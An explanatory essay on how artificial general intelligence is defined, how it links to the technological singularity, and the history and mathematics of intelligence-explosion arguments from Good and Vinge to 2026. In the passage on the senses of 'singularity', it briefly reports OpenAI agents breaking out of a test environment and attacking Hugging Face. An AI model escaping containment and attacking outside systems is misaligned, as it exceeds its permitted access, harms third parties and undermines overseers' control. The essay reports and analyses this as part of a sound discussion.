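# General AI and the technological singularity: how they are linked, and the case that general AI is not near

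## What general AI and the singularity mean, and how they are linked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is AI that can do the full range of mental work at least as well as a person, including arithmetic, law, planning a wedding and working out why a colleague is upset. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical progress accelerates beyond human control, or after which nobody can predict what will happen.

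An old argument links general AI to the singularity. Designing machines is mental work, so a machine that equals people at mental work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The statistician I. J. Good published the argument in 1965, and the novelist Vernor Vinge later brought it to a wide audience. For decades it had little practical importance because nobody was close to building such a machine. In 2016 it was still close to official consensus that nobody was about to build one. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia both said that AGI had arrived. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "AGI" means.

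### Narrow, general and superhuman

For most of its history, AI has been narrow, meaning that each program handled one task or field, such as chess or translation. A general-purpose model is a single model that people can use for many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT are familiar examples. Their developers train them to predict the next word in a text, and the same model can then translate, write programs and answer medical questions.

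Whether such a model counts as AGI depends on whether the definition requires breadth, skill or both. Musser treats the two as independent dimensions in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for anything else. The first large language models could attempt almost any task in words but were barely articulate. If breadth alone is enough, AGI already exists, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023. Most definitions also require roughly human skill, which makes them much harder to satisfy.

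Superintelligence is AI far more able than the best people in nearly all fields. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, compares it with a hypothetical team of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. A superintelligence would reliably outperform that team, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The team is limited to the technology of 2010 so that it can't build a superintelligence to solve the problem. DeepMind's AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it isn't a superintelligence because it can only play Go.

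An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress keeps speeding up. It is one way of getting from AGI to superintelligence.

### Three kinds of AGI definition

Some definitions of general AI compare the machine with the human mind. DeepMind defines it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report on a *Financial Times* interview. Genewein and colleagues, who also work at DeepMind, require only the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The example below shows how large the difference between "all" and "most" is.

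Other definitions of AGI are based on the work it can do. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from an independent evaluator of AI systems, quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Some definitions use financial or economic measures instead. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI and Microsoft at first agreed to consider AGI achieved once an AI system could generate at least $100 billion in profits. METR also lists a definition that requires 10% annual growth in the world economy.

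In the remaining family of definitions, a mind's generality depends on how quickly it learns unfamiliar skills, not on how many it already has. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) explains that ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, aims to measure progress toward systems that acquire new skills efficiently. ARC Prize also cautions that a near-perfect score on its latest test would not prove AGI. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the entire internet first.

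Suppose a company sells a system for office work that drafts contracts, writes software, closes the accounts and handles complaints. It works without supervision and does better than the staff in most desk jobs, but its training is over and its memory is fixed. If someone teaches it a card game invented yesterday, it plays no better after a hundred rounds than it did in the first, while a ten-year-old has learned the game by the fifth.

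This system probably passes OpenAI's test, but it has no body, and the charter's wording does not exclude nursing or bricklaying from economically valuable work. It would pass under the Chinese report's paraphrase, which limits the standard to most economically valuable *cognitive* labour. It clearly fails the learning test. It also fails DeepMind's "all the cognitive abilities" standard, since learning from experience is one of those abilities, but it could still pass the version that requires matching the median human on most tasks, which allows a single gap. It might fail the $100 billion test simply because a competitor sells something similar at cost.

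In the reverse case, a system that learns any new game as fast as the child does, but knows no law or bookkeeping and costs $10,000 an hour to run, would pass the learning test and fail the economic one. A claim that AGI has or hasn't arrived therefore means little unless the speaker specifies a definition. Since 2019, researchers have tried to turn some of these definitions into scores.

### Three senses of "singularity"

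The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Suppose x is the level of technology. If x grows in proportion to its own size, then dx/dt = kx, and growth is exponential, so x doubles at regular intervals but is always finite. If the growth rate also rises in proportion to x, then dx/dt = kx², and growth is hyperbolic. The solution is x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t), where x₀ is the starting level, and the denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kx₀). If both curves start at 10% a year, the exponential one multiplies x by about 2.7 in ten years. The hyperbolic one doubles x by year 5, again by year 7.5 and again by year 8.75, and passes every finite value before year 10.

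No physical quantity becomes infinite on a finite date. Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, and note that in finite systems frictions usually slow the growth rate long before the critical date, producing an S-shaped curve. The critical date is therefore best read as the date by which the formula must have stopped holding. The formula may still describe the years before that quite well, and growth in those years would be dramatic.

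In another sense, the singularity is the point beyond which people can't predict what happens, because minds greater than theirs are making the discoveries and perhaps the decisions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, attributes a version of this idea to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects an unmistakable break after which technological progress becomes impossible to predict. Fast growth doesn't necessarily make the future unpredictable, since even a very steep exponential curve may be easy to extrapolate. A world with modest growth could also be hard to predict if its inhabitants no longer understood why things were happening.

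In its loosest sense, the singularity means a very rapid acceleration. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in a June 2025 essay that the change would be gradual, with each new capability soon becoming routine, and said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The payments company Stripe said in a company letter that the singularity began on January 1, 2026, though it conceded that the term is fuzzy. TechSpot reports that Stripe's evidence was a huge increase in the rate at which people start new firms. That increase is decent evidence that some trend has changed, but it isn't evidence about whether growth is hyperbolic or the future unpredictable, and cheaper paperwork might produce the same increase.

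Public arguments tend to switch between these senses or use none of them. Altman's July remark came days after OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident wasn't the singularity, because the agents were still pursuing a task humans had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. Both could be right, because Jackson was talking about control and Altman about pace.

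### The chain from AGI to a singularity

The usual argument is that AGI would automate AI research, creating a feedback loop that leads to superintelligence and then to a transformed economy. Each step rests on its own assumptions.

Automated AI research means AI systems designing, coding and testing new AI systems. An AGI that can do all mental work can do this by definition, but one defined by the level of the median human need not be able to, because the median human can't do AI research. METR's briefing avoids this problem by defining AGI as AI that does the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last months. Genewein and colleagues argue instead that anyone with enough computers can copy an AI, memory included, speed it up and run many copies at once, so even artificial researchers no better than human ones could together do a lot of research.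 This assumes that they are cheap to run, since an AGI that costs more per hour than a human researcher would change little at first.

For automated research to become a feedback loop, its results have to make the artificial researchers better, faster or cheaper, and the gain has to more than offset the growing difficulty of the next improvement. The most obvious ways to achieve this are better code and better chip designs. AI systems can also generate their own training data, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games. Genewein and colleagues add division of labour, where specialised agents free up resources for more specialised agents.

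Something like a weak loop already exists. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, said in an interview that AI models increasingly help to develop their successors and that this led to the recent leap in Google's models, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. He also said that Google would keep human oversight of the process. His account shows that AI contributes to AI research, but not that the loop is accelerating. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in a study from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that rising automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace.

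Reaching superintelligence requires that intelligence above the human level be possible, and that the self-improvement loop last long enough to get there. The first condition is easier to accept. Ben Goertzel, another early champion of AGI, told Musser that the human level is an arbitrary point, and that it would be a strange coincidence if machines could reach it and then go no further. How long this would take is an open question. Sarma and colleagues describe the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories, in which a fast takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries.

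Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasts of AI's economic effects often run together: a capability exists, people put it into widely used products, and society measurably changes. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged adoption by two to four decades. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months. We can't infer much from either comparison, because signing up for a chatbot is far easier than rebuilding a factory, and AI may be able to help with its own adoption in a way that electric motors could not. The chain from general AI to the singularity also depends on intelligence being what the economy lacks. If the shortage is of power stations, permits or trust, a superintelligence could exist in a laboratory for some time before it had a visible effect on growth figures.

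The three senses of "singularity" refer to different parts of this chain. Infinite growth occurs in some equations for the loop, the horizon comes with superintelligence, and a speed-up would appear in the economy.

If each of the four moves has an 80% chance, given the one before, the whole chain has a chance of about 41%, so the conclusion is not obvious even once AGI exists. But 41% would be a poor estimate of the chance of superintelligence, because the loop is only one way to reach it. Genewein and colleagues describe three others: running more and larger systems, a new method of building AI, and large groups of AGI agents that are collectively far more capable than any member.

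### Why AGI may not be enough

Research tends to get harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI research also gets harder, a growing number of artificial researchers might only keep progress steady.

They reply that artificial researchers are much easier to multiply than human ones, who take years to train. They estimate that effective computing power grows roughly tenfold a year. Chips improve by a factor of 1.5, spending grows by a factor of 2.5 and algorithms improve by a factor of 3, which makes 11.25, and they round down. At that rate, a laboratory could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after a little more than a year. It would take somewhat longer without the extra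 spending, which they admit should be left out. This seems a good answer to the worry about headcount.

Faster thinking doesn't shorten the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run or for factories to make new chips. Suppose thinking takes up half the time of a research project and experiments the other half. Even infinitely fast thinkers would still need half the original time to finish it. Better thinkers could choose better experiments and so need fewer of them, which would shift this limit but not remove it. How much of AI research consists of waiting is an empirical question, and probably the most important one here.

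Other obstacles are harder to quantify. A loop needs a way to tell whether the new system is better than the old one, and nobody has a good general test for abilities beyond the human level. If the test is poor, the loop optimises for the flaws in the test. Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind authors, suspects that systems trained on human writing may be limited to human concepts. The report gives the example of a model trained only on texts from before Newton, which seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. Governments might also deliberately slow the process. On the view in the RAND study that stresses such bottlenecks, superintelligence could come a decade or more after AI fully automates research.

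### Why AGI may not be needed

Much of AI research consists of writing and running code, often with a numerical result that shows whether an idea worked. The companies that build AI also have strong reasons to automate this work first. A system could excel at it but be unable to run a restaurant. Such a system would fall short of AGI on any broad definition, yet it could still start the self-improvement loop. METR mentions the possibility that systems short of AGI could substantially automate AI research, and Genewein and colleagues likewise expect that such systems may speed it up. AGI would then be a result of the loop, whereas the usual account treats it as the cause.

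One of the definitions of AGI that Sarma and colleagues collect is a system that can automate nearly all of AI research and development. This makes the first step in the chain, that AGI could do AI research, true by definition. But a system could then count as AGI even if it couldn't do ordinary tasks such as planning a dinner.

Evidence that AI will stay good at some tasks and poor at others for another twenty years would not show that runaway progress is at least that far off, because AI research could be one of the tasks it is good at. If AGI arrived next year, that would not show that a singularity would soon follow. The conditions under which AI research done by AI could lead to runaway progress, and the evidence from 2023 to 2026 on whether they hold, are a separate question from how general the systems are.

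### The dispute in December 2026

Researchers and executives disagreed publicly about whether AGI had arrived after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of "the AGI era" and said that he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, a body of researchers, observed that neither had named a definition or a test. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who helped bring the term into use, replied that it was too early to declare AGI and that he thought Astra fell short even of OpenAI's own standard, 凤凰网科技 reports. Legg is not sceptical about AGI in the near future, however. The same week, his company launched an institute to study life after AGI, and Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reported its view that AGI is close.

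People who expect AGI very soon disagree over whether it is already here. They have a separate disagreement with researchers who think today's methods lack something important. Despite their interest in superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the current recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI. They name continual learning and reliable decision-making among the missing parts, and they expect some of these to come from extending present methods. Goertzel found that Astra was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. The people at the far end of the range that Sarma and colleagues described early in 2026 think that deep learning, the technique behind all these models, will hit fundamental limits, and they put AGI in the 2050s or later. Even their position has shifted somewhat since 2016, because general-purpose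 models are now in daily use. Sceptics now have to base their case on how well such models learn, reason and perform in unfamiliar situations.

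## 1958–1993: the argument that a human-level machine leads to runaway progress

Later writers on technology took the word "singularity" from an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann* (1958), his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human life could not go on as before. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in a single sentence that doesn't mention thinking machines, and it's unclear who chose the word. The remark isn't much use as a forecast. Ulam also wrote that von Neumann had mostly been right about the events leading to the Second World War, but wrong about another calamity that he thought extremely likely soon after it.

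The argument about machines has a separate origin. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control, according to Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). I. J. Good then described how this could happen. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good argued that the hard part is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby but spent only about a million of them on human forms, so Good expected the step from lizard to baby to be mainly a matter of money. A baby's intelligence would cost many times more than a lizard's, and the infant Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than an ordinary baby's. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger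 and far more economical one.

Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He admitted that machines might reach a limit and turn out to be merely very useful, able to retrieve information, translate, and write poetry that gifted people would find uninspired, but he thought this was unlikely. He also considered that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing.

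### Good's argument, step by step

The famous version came in 1965, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
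3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same, so there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the repetition in step 4 is only implicit in Good's text.

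The weak point is step 3. It follows from the first two steps that the machine designs machines better than any person does, but not that it can design one better than itself. Suppose people build a machine that scores 100 on some scale of ability, and 105 is the most any machine can reach. The machine would be the best designer in history, but its successors could gain at most five points.

One reasonable repair is that people are worse designers than the machine and still managed to build it, so a better designer should be able to build something better than it. This works if people succeeded mainly through skill at design, but less well if they did it by buying larger computers or giving the machine a longer education, since a better designer doesn't automatically have more of either. Good's own 1962 recipe relied on both. The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument with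 an explicit premise to fill this gap.

Surpassing "any person, however clever" is also a weaker requirement than it sounds, because it takes thousands of engineers to design a modern computer. A machine could outperform each of them and still contribute less than the whole group. Thousands of copies of the machine could match the group if they were cheap enough, but Good's four steps leave out the cost.

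Step 4 also has a gap, because endless improvement can add up to little. If the first machine scores 1 and its successors add a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, every machine designs a better one but none ever reaches 2. An explosion happens only if the gains don't shrink this quickly. Good gave no argument that they wouldn't, though he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

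### Vinge's four routes and his dates

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, used the argument to make a claim about the limits of prediction. He wrote in *Omni* magazine in 1983 that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He described the result as a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*).

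The longer statement is Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge thought that von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the whole point, and without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He listed four ways it might come about:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
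- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvements to the human brain

Only the first of these needs anything like general AI. Vinge called the combination of people and machines "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also thought the internet was progressing fastest of the projects he listed and might lead to the singularity before anything else. The internet has since connected billions of people without any obvious sign of becoming intelligent itself, and as of 2026 most of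 the debate is about the first route.

Good's 1965 argument begins with a machine that is already far above the human level, while Vinge's begins with one equal to a human. Vinge wrote that if people can build such a machine, there is little doubt that they can build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards, but he offered hardly any support for this. The easiest way to improve on a human-level machine is to run it faster, and Vinge doubted how much this would achieve. He called a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would arrive at any human insight. A fast enough human-level machine would still do a great deal of research in a year, but it is less clear whether it would have ideas that no human could have.

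Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Good's date of 1978 and the end of the twentieth century have both passed, while Vinge's range ends four years from now.

Vinge based his dates mostly on trends in computer hardware, but how much hardware was needed was very uncertain. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority of participants thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that machines would match it in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, which might make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing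 power doubles every two years, closing the smaller gap takes about 20 years and closing the larger one about 66. Vinge accepted that if the larger figure was right, there might never be a singularity. In that case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. He also listed signs that a singularity was coming, including automation moving steadily into higher-level jobs.

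Klainerman, a mathematician who works on black holes, quotes Vinge to disagree with him. He argues that present systems improve against goals that people set, such as predicting the next word, and he asks what goal of that kind could have led anyone from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He compares self-improving AI with the attempt to make life in a laboratory, where chemists have produced many of the components but not a self-sustaining cell. If he's right, the machine in Good's first step will be very hard to build, since a machine that can't invent new concepts doesn't surpass people at every intellectual activity. This doesn't settle what would follow if such a machine were built. His objection is more damaging to the idea of a self-improvement loop that starts with a lesser machine, because that loop might stall the first time it needed a new idea.

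### How fast the loop would run

Neither Good nor Vinge gave an equation. The simplest one is dx/dt = k·xᵖ, which includes the exponential (p = 1) and hyperbolic (p = 2) curves from the previous section. The variable x is the ability of the best system, k sets the pace, and p measures how strongly the rate of improvement depends on present ability. A system that is twice as able improves less than twice as fast if p is below 1 and more than twice as fast if p is above 1.

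Let x start at 1 and again grow at 10% a year at first (k = 0.1). With p = 0.5, x = (1 + 0.05t)², which is 2.25 after ten years. For any p above 1, x becomes infinite at t = 1/((p − 1)k).

| p | x after ten years | When x becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | never |
| 1 | 2.72 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | year 100 |
| 1.5 | 4 | year 20 |
| 2 | infinite | year 10 |

Good's four steps are compatible with every row. Even with p = 0.5, each system improves on the last forever, although the percentage growth rate keeps falling. So the verbal argument isn't enough to show whether there will be an explosion, and someone has to estimate p, which seems hard. Of the curves for p = 1 and p = 1.1, only the second ever reaches infinity, but after ten years they differ by about 5%, which could easily disappear in the noise of real measurements.

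In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff derived an equation of this kind from assumptions about money and researchers. He started from a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields it was built for, presumably mathematics, science and industry. Such a machine would fall well short of general AI. He thought that about ten years later there could be ten thousand copies, which together would match the world's computer scientists. Unlike Good, he distinguished between matching one researcher and matching the whole profession.

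His model has two equations. Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial, with 1 as its starting size, and let v be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. Spending adds artificial researchers, so dc/dt = R·v, where R is the rate of spending. Researchers make computing cheaper, so v grows at the percentage rate A·c. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, which makes v double every four years if the community stays the same size, as he thought it was doing in 1985. Combining the two gives

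dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The c² means that p is effectively 2 once c is large, and c reaches infinity on a finite date for any positive amount of spending. With R = 1, enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at starting prices, that date is about four and a half years away. With R = 0.1, it is about 11 years away. With R = 0.01, a budget 99% smaller than the first, it is a little over 21 years away, a delay of only about 17 years.

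The result is much more sensitive to the second equation, which assumes that twice as many researchers always double the growth rate of v, however far v has already risen. If each doubling of v instead doubles the research needed for the next one, the equations become dv/dt = A·c and dc/dt = R·v, whose solutions are exponentials. With the same loop and budget as before, and R = 0.1, both quantities settle into doubling about every five years, and neither becomes infinite in a finite time.

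Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, and he said the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling. He forecast that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years. He asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year. By his estimates of hardware costs, the 11 years would start around 2025, when ten thousand brain-sized machines would cost $100 million, and end around 2036. He thought hardware was easier than the main bottleneck, a general theory of problem solving, which he expected in 1 to 50 years.

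Ord gives a simplified version of the same idea. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and the researchers are themselves computers, the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Moravec, in work published in 1999 and 2003, found that the speeds don't have to double. If successive generations are 4, 9 and 16 times as fast as the first, and each takes correspondingly less time to produce, infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years. If they are only 2, 3 and 4 times as fast, the total time grows without limit, though it takes about 12,000 generations to pass 20 years.

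In all of these versions, the infinity comes from the steps getting shorter. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time, and shows that if it has any minimum, growth cannot reach infinity by a finite date, however much each step achieves. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result for its own model with a fixed delay. Since it takes time to build a chip factory or train a model, a minimum seems almost certain. Growth can still be faster than exponential. An ability that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and kept to that pattern, would eventually overtake every exponential curve without ever reaching infinity.

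A minimum generation time is not very reassuring, though. A loop that doubled ability every month and could never go faster would be only exponential, but it would still multiply ability by 4,096 in a year.

### The population curve that ended in November 2026

One hyperbolic forecast, about people rather than machines, can already be checked against events. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and looked for a curve that fitted them. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three electrical engineering researchers thought humans might be an exception, because people can communicate and join forces against nature. A larger population might then be better at keeping its members alive, so its growth rate would rise with its size.

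They fitted the formula

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In the terms used above, p is about 2. The typical error was about 7% across nearly two thousand years, which is impressive for a formula with three adjustable numbers. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero in November 2026, and the paper's full title names Friday the 13th.

The exact day was partly a joke. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, according to an alumni article, UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020). According to the paper's subtitle, population approaches infinity "if it grows as it has grown". Von Foerster and colleagues wanted people to change that pattern of growth, and suggested reducing the average family to just above two children.

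A month before the formula's date in November 2026, Li and colleagues noted that world population was still finite. It was a little over 8 billion on the date itself. The formula is wrong even allowing for its margin of error, because moving its date to the middle of 2032 still gives more than 30 billion people for November 2026. The real population had fallen below the formula's predictions long before then. For 2020, the formula gives about 27 billion, but the true figure was about 7.8 billion.

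Judged by total population, the forecast still looked successful in 1994, after 34 years and halfway to doomsday. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that there were slightly more people than the formula required. But population was growing by only about 1.5% a year, while the formula needed about 3%. The total was still ahead because population had been above the curve in the 1960s, and slower growth took decades to use up that lead. For a curve like this, the growth rate shows that a forecast is failing much earlier than the total does.

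Scott Alexander, in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), explains that the curve depended on a loop in which more people produced more technology and more technology supported more people. The second half of this loop stopped working in the 1960s, when population growth began to slow even though technology kept improving. Growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because food or space ran out.

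Von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated the population from under 3 billion to infinity, mostly through conditions nobody had ever observed. They had reassured readers that they were going only 4% beyond their last observation, but that figure measures time. Any hyperbola has this problem near the date when it reaches infinity, because the last few years of the curve contain nearly all of the growth. The formula also fails for the distant past. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, which its inventors pointed out was well beyond any estimate of the age of the universe.

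Even so, the population growth rate did rise with population for a very long time, and the economist Michael Kremer found the same pattern in 1993 in estimates going back much further. Alexander suggests that AI could revive the loop by turning money into researchers without waiting for people to be born and grow up, which is the process Solomonoff's first equation describes. This loop would not depend on how many children people want, but it would depend on continued spending on computers and on research not getting too hard too quickly. Nobody could have told from the 24 population estimates used in 1960 which part of the earlier loop would fail.

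## 1997–2012: general intelligence is named and measured, and the argument is tested

A loop in which machines do the research requires machines capable of it, but in the 1990s few people in AI were trying to build one. Early predictions of human-level machines had failed so badly that many researchers avoided the subject for fear of looking like dreamers. They worked on separate problems such as speech recognition, where they could check and sell their results. "AI" came to mean this kind of work, so people who still wanted a machine with general abilities needed another name for it.

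### A new name for the old goal

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. The paper considers what would happen if general AI arrived alongside microscopic machines that can copy themselves. A country could then use software equal to a human mind to manufacture arms without workers. A rival that started one doubling period later would have half as many arms. Gubrud also expected the world economy to stop being organised around wage labour.

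The name spread from a different source. In about 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for a better one, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

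The obvious alternative was Ray Kurzweil's term "strong AI", but its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly rude to the people who built IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Philosophers had also been using "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. "General" had the advantage of recalling the g factor, which psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel admitted that no real system is completely general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

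In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) distinguished work on general intelligence from ordinary AI research by its explicit aim of engineering such intelligence in the short term. The term "artificial general intelligence" therefore began as the name of a research programme, which doesn't need a criterion for when its goal has been met. This may be one reason why people who have used the term for twenty years still disagree about whether a given system qualifies.

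### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg also wanted a definition precise enough for mathematics. With Marcus Hutter, he collected some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, then turned each part of that phrase into a symbol:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

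- π is the agent. It can be any rule, or any person, that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
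- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of their example environments, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices this after some rounds and changes its guess. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal from the rewards alone, so the measure is mainly about learning.

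The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because intelligent people prefer simple explanations. Almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but we'd think it odd if someone chose that answer.

The formula gives far more weight to simpler environments. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one of 20 bits about one in a million. Deep Blue therefore scores very badly, because it excels in one fairly complex environment and is useless in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial program that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation. They also admit that people might not score very highly, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. This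 makes the measure awkward as a definition of AGI. It ranks agents, but nobody knows where a person would rank.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly either. Finding a 1,000-bit program for an environment shows that K is at most 1,000. To show that K is exactly 1,000, one would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those keep running with no sign of whether they will stop. No general method can tell which programs eventually stop (the halting problem). *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests avoiding this problem by giving more weight to environments that a computer can simulate quickly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original measure as a theoretical definition that researchers can't apply directly to real agents. Legg and Hutter had expected this, and proposed testing agents on a large sample of environments with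 a computable substitute for K.

The score also depends on the programming language used to measure K. Legg and Hutter reply that switching between reasonable languages adds only a small constant to the length of a program. But every added bit halves a weight, so a constant of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Deep Blue would score fairly high in a language with chess built in as a single command, so their reply depends heavily on which languages count as reasonable.

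The best possible agent under this measure is AIXI, which Hutter had already described. It considers every environment compatible with what it has seen, gives more credence to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI cannot be built, for the same reason that K cannot be computed, but it has long been used as a reference point. Legg and Hutter both worked on the 2026 DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, which puts this kind of agent at the upper end of the scale of machine intelligence.

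### Kurzweil's sixteen years

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029, and he set the singularity at 2045.

Kurzweil expected the years between to bring mostly growth in computing power. He thought that in the early 2030s, the computing power produced each year would roughly equal that of all living human brains. He didn't count this as the singularity, because it would not yet have expanded human intelligence very much. By 2045, he expected the computing power produced each year to be about a billion times that of all the human brains of 2005. Unlike in Good's version of events, where machines leave people far behind, people would share in this growth by merging with the machines through tiny devices in their brains.

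A billionfold increase in about fifteen years requires a doubling every six months. If chips improve 1.5-fold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give, a dollar would buy only about 440 times as much computing power after fifteen years. On hardware alone, Kurzweil's second date looks out of reach without an enormous rise in spending. Adding their figure for better algorithms brings the total gain to about six billionfold. This makes the date more plausible, but only if both trends last another fifteen years and a unit of computing power keeps producing a unit of intelligence.

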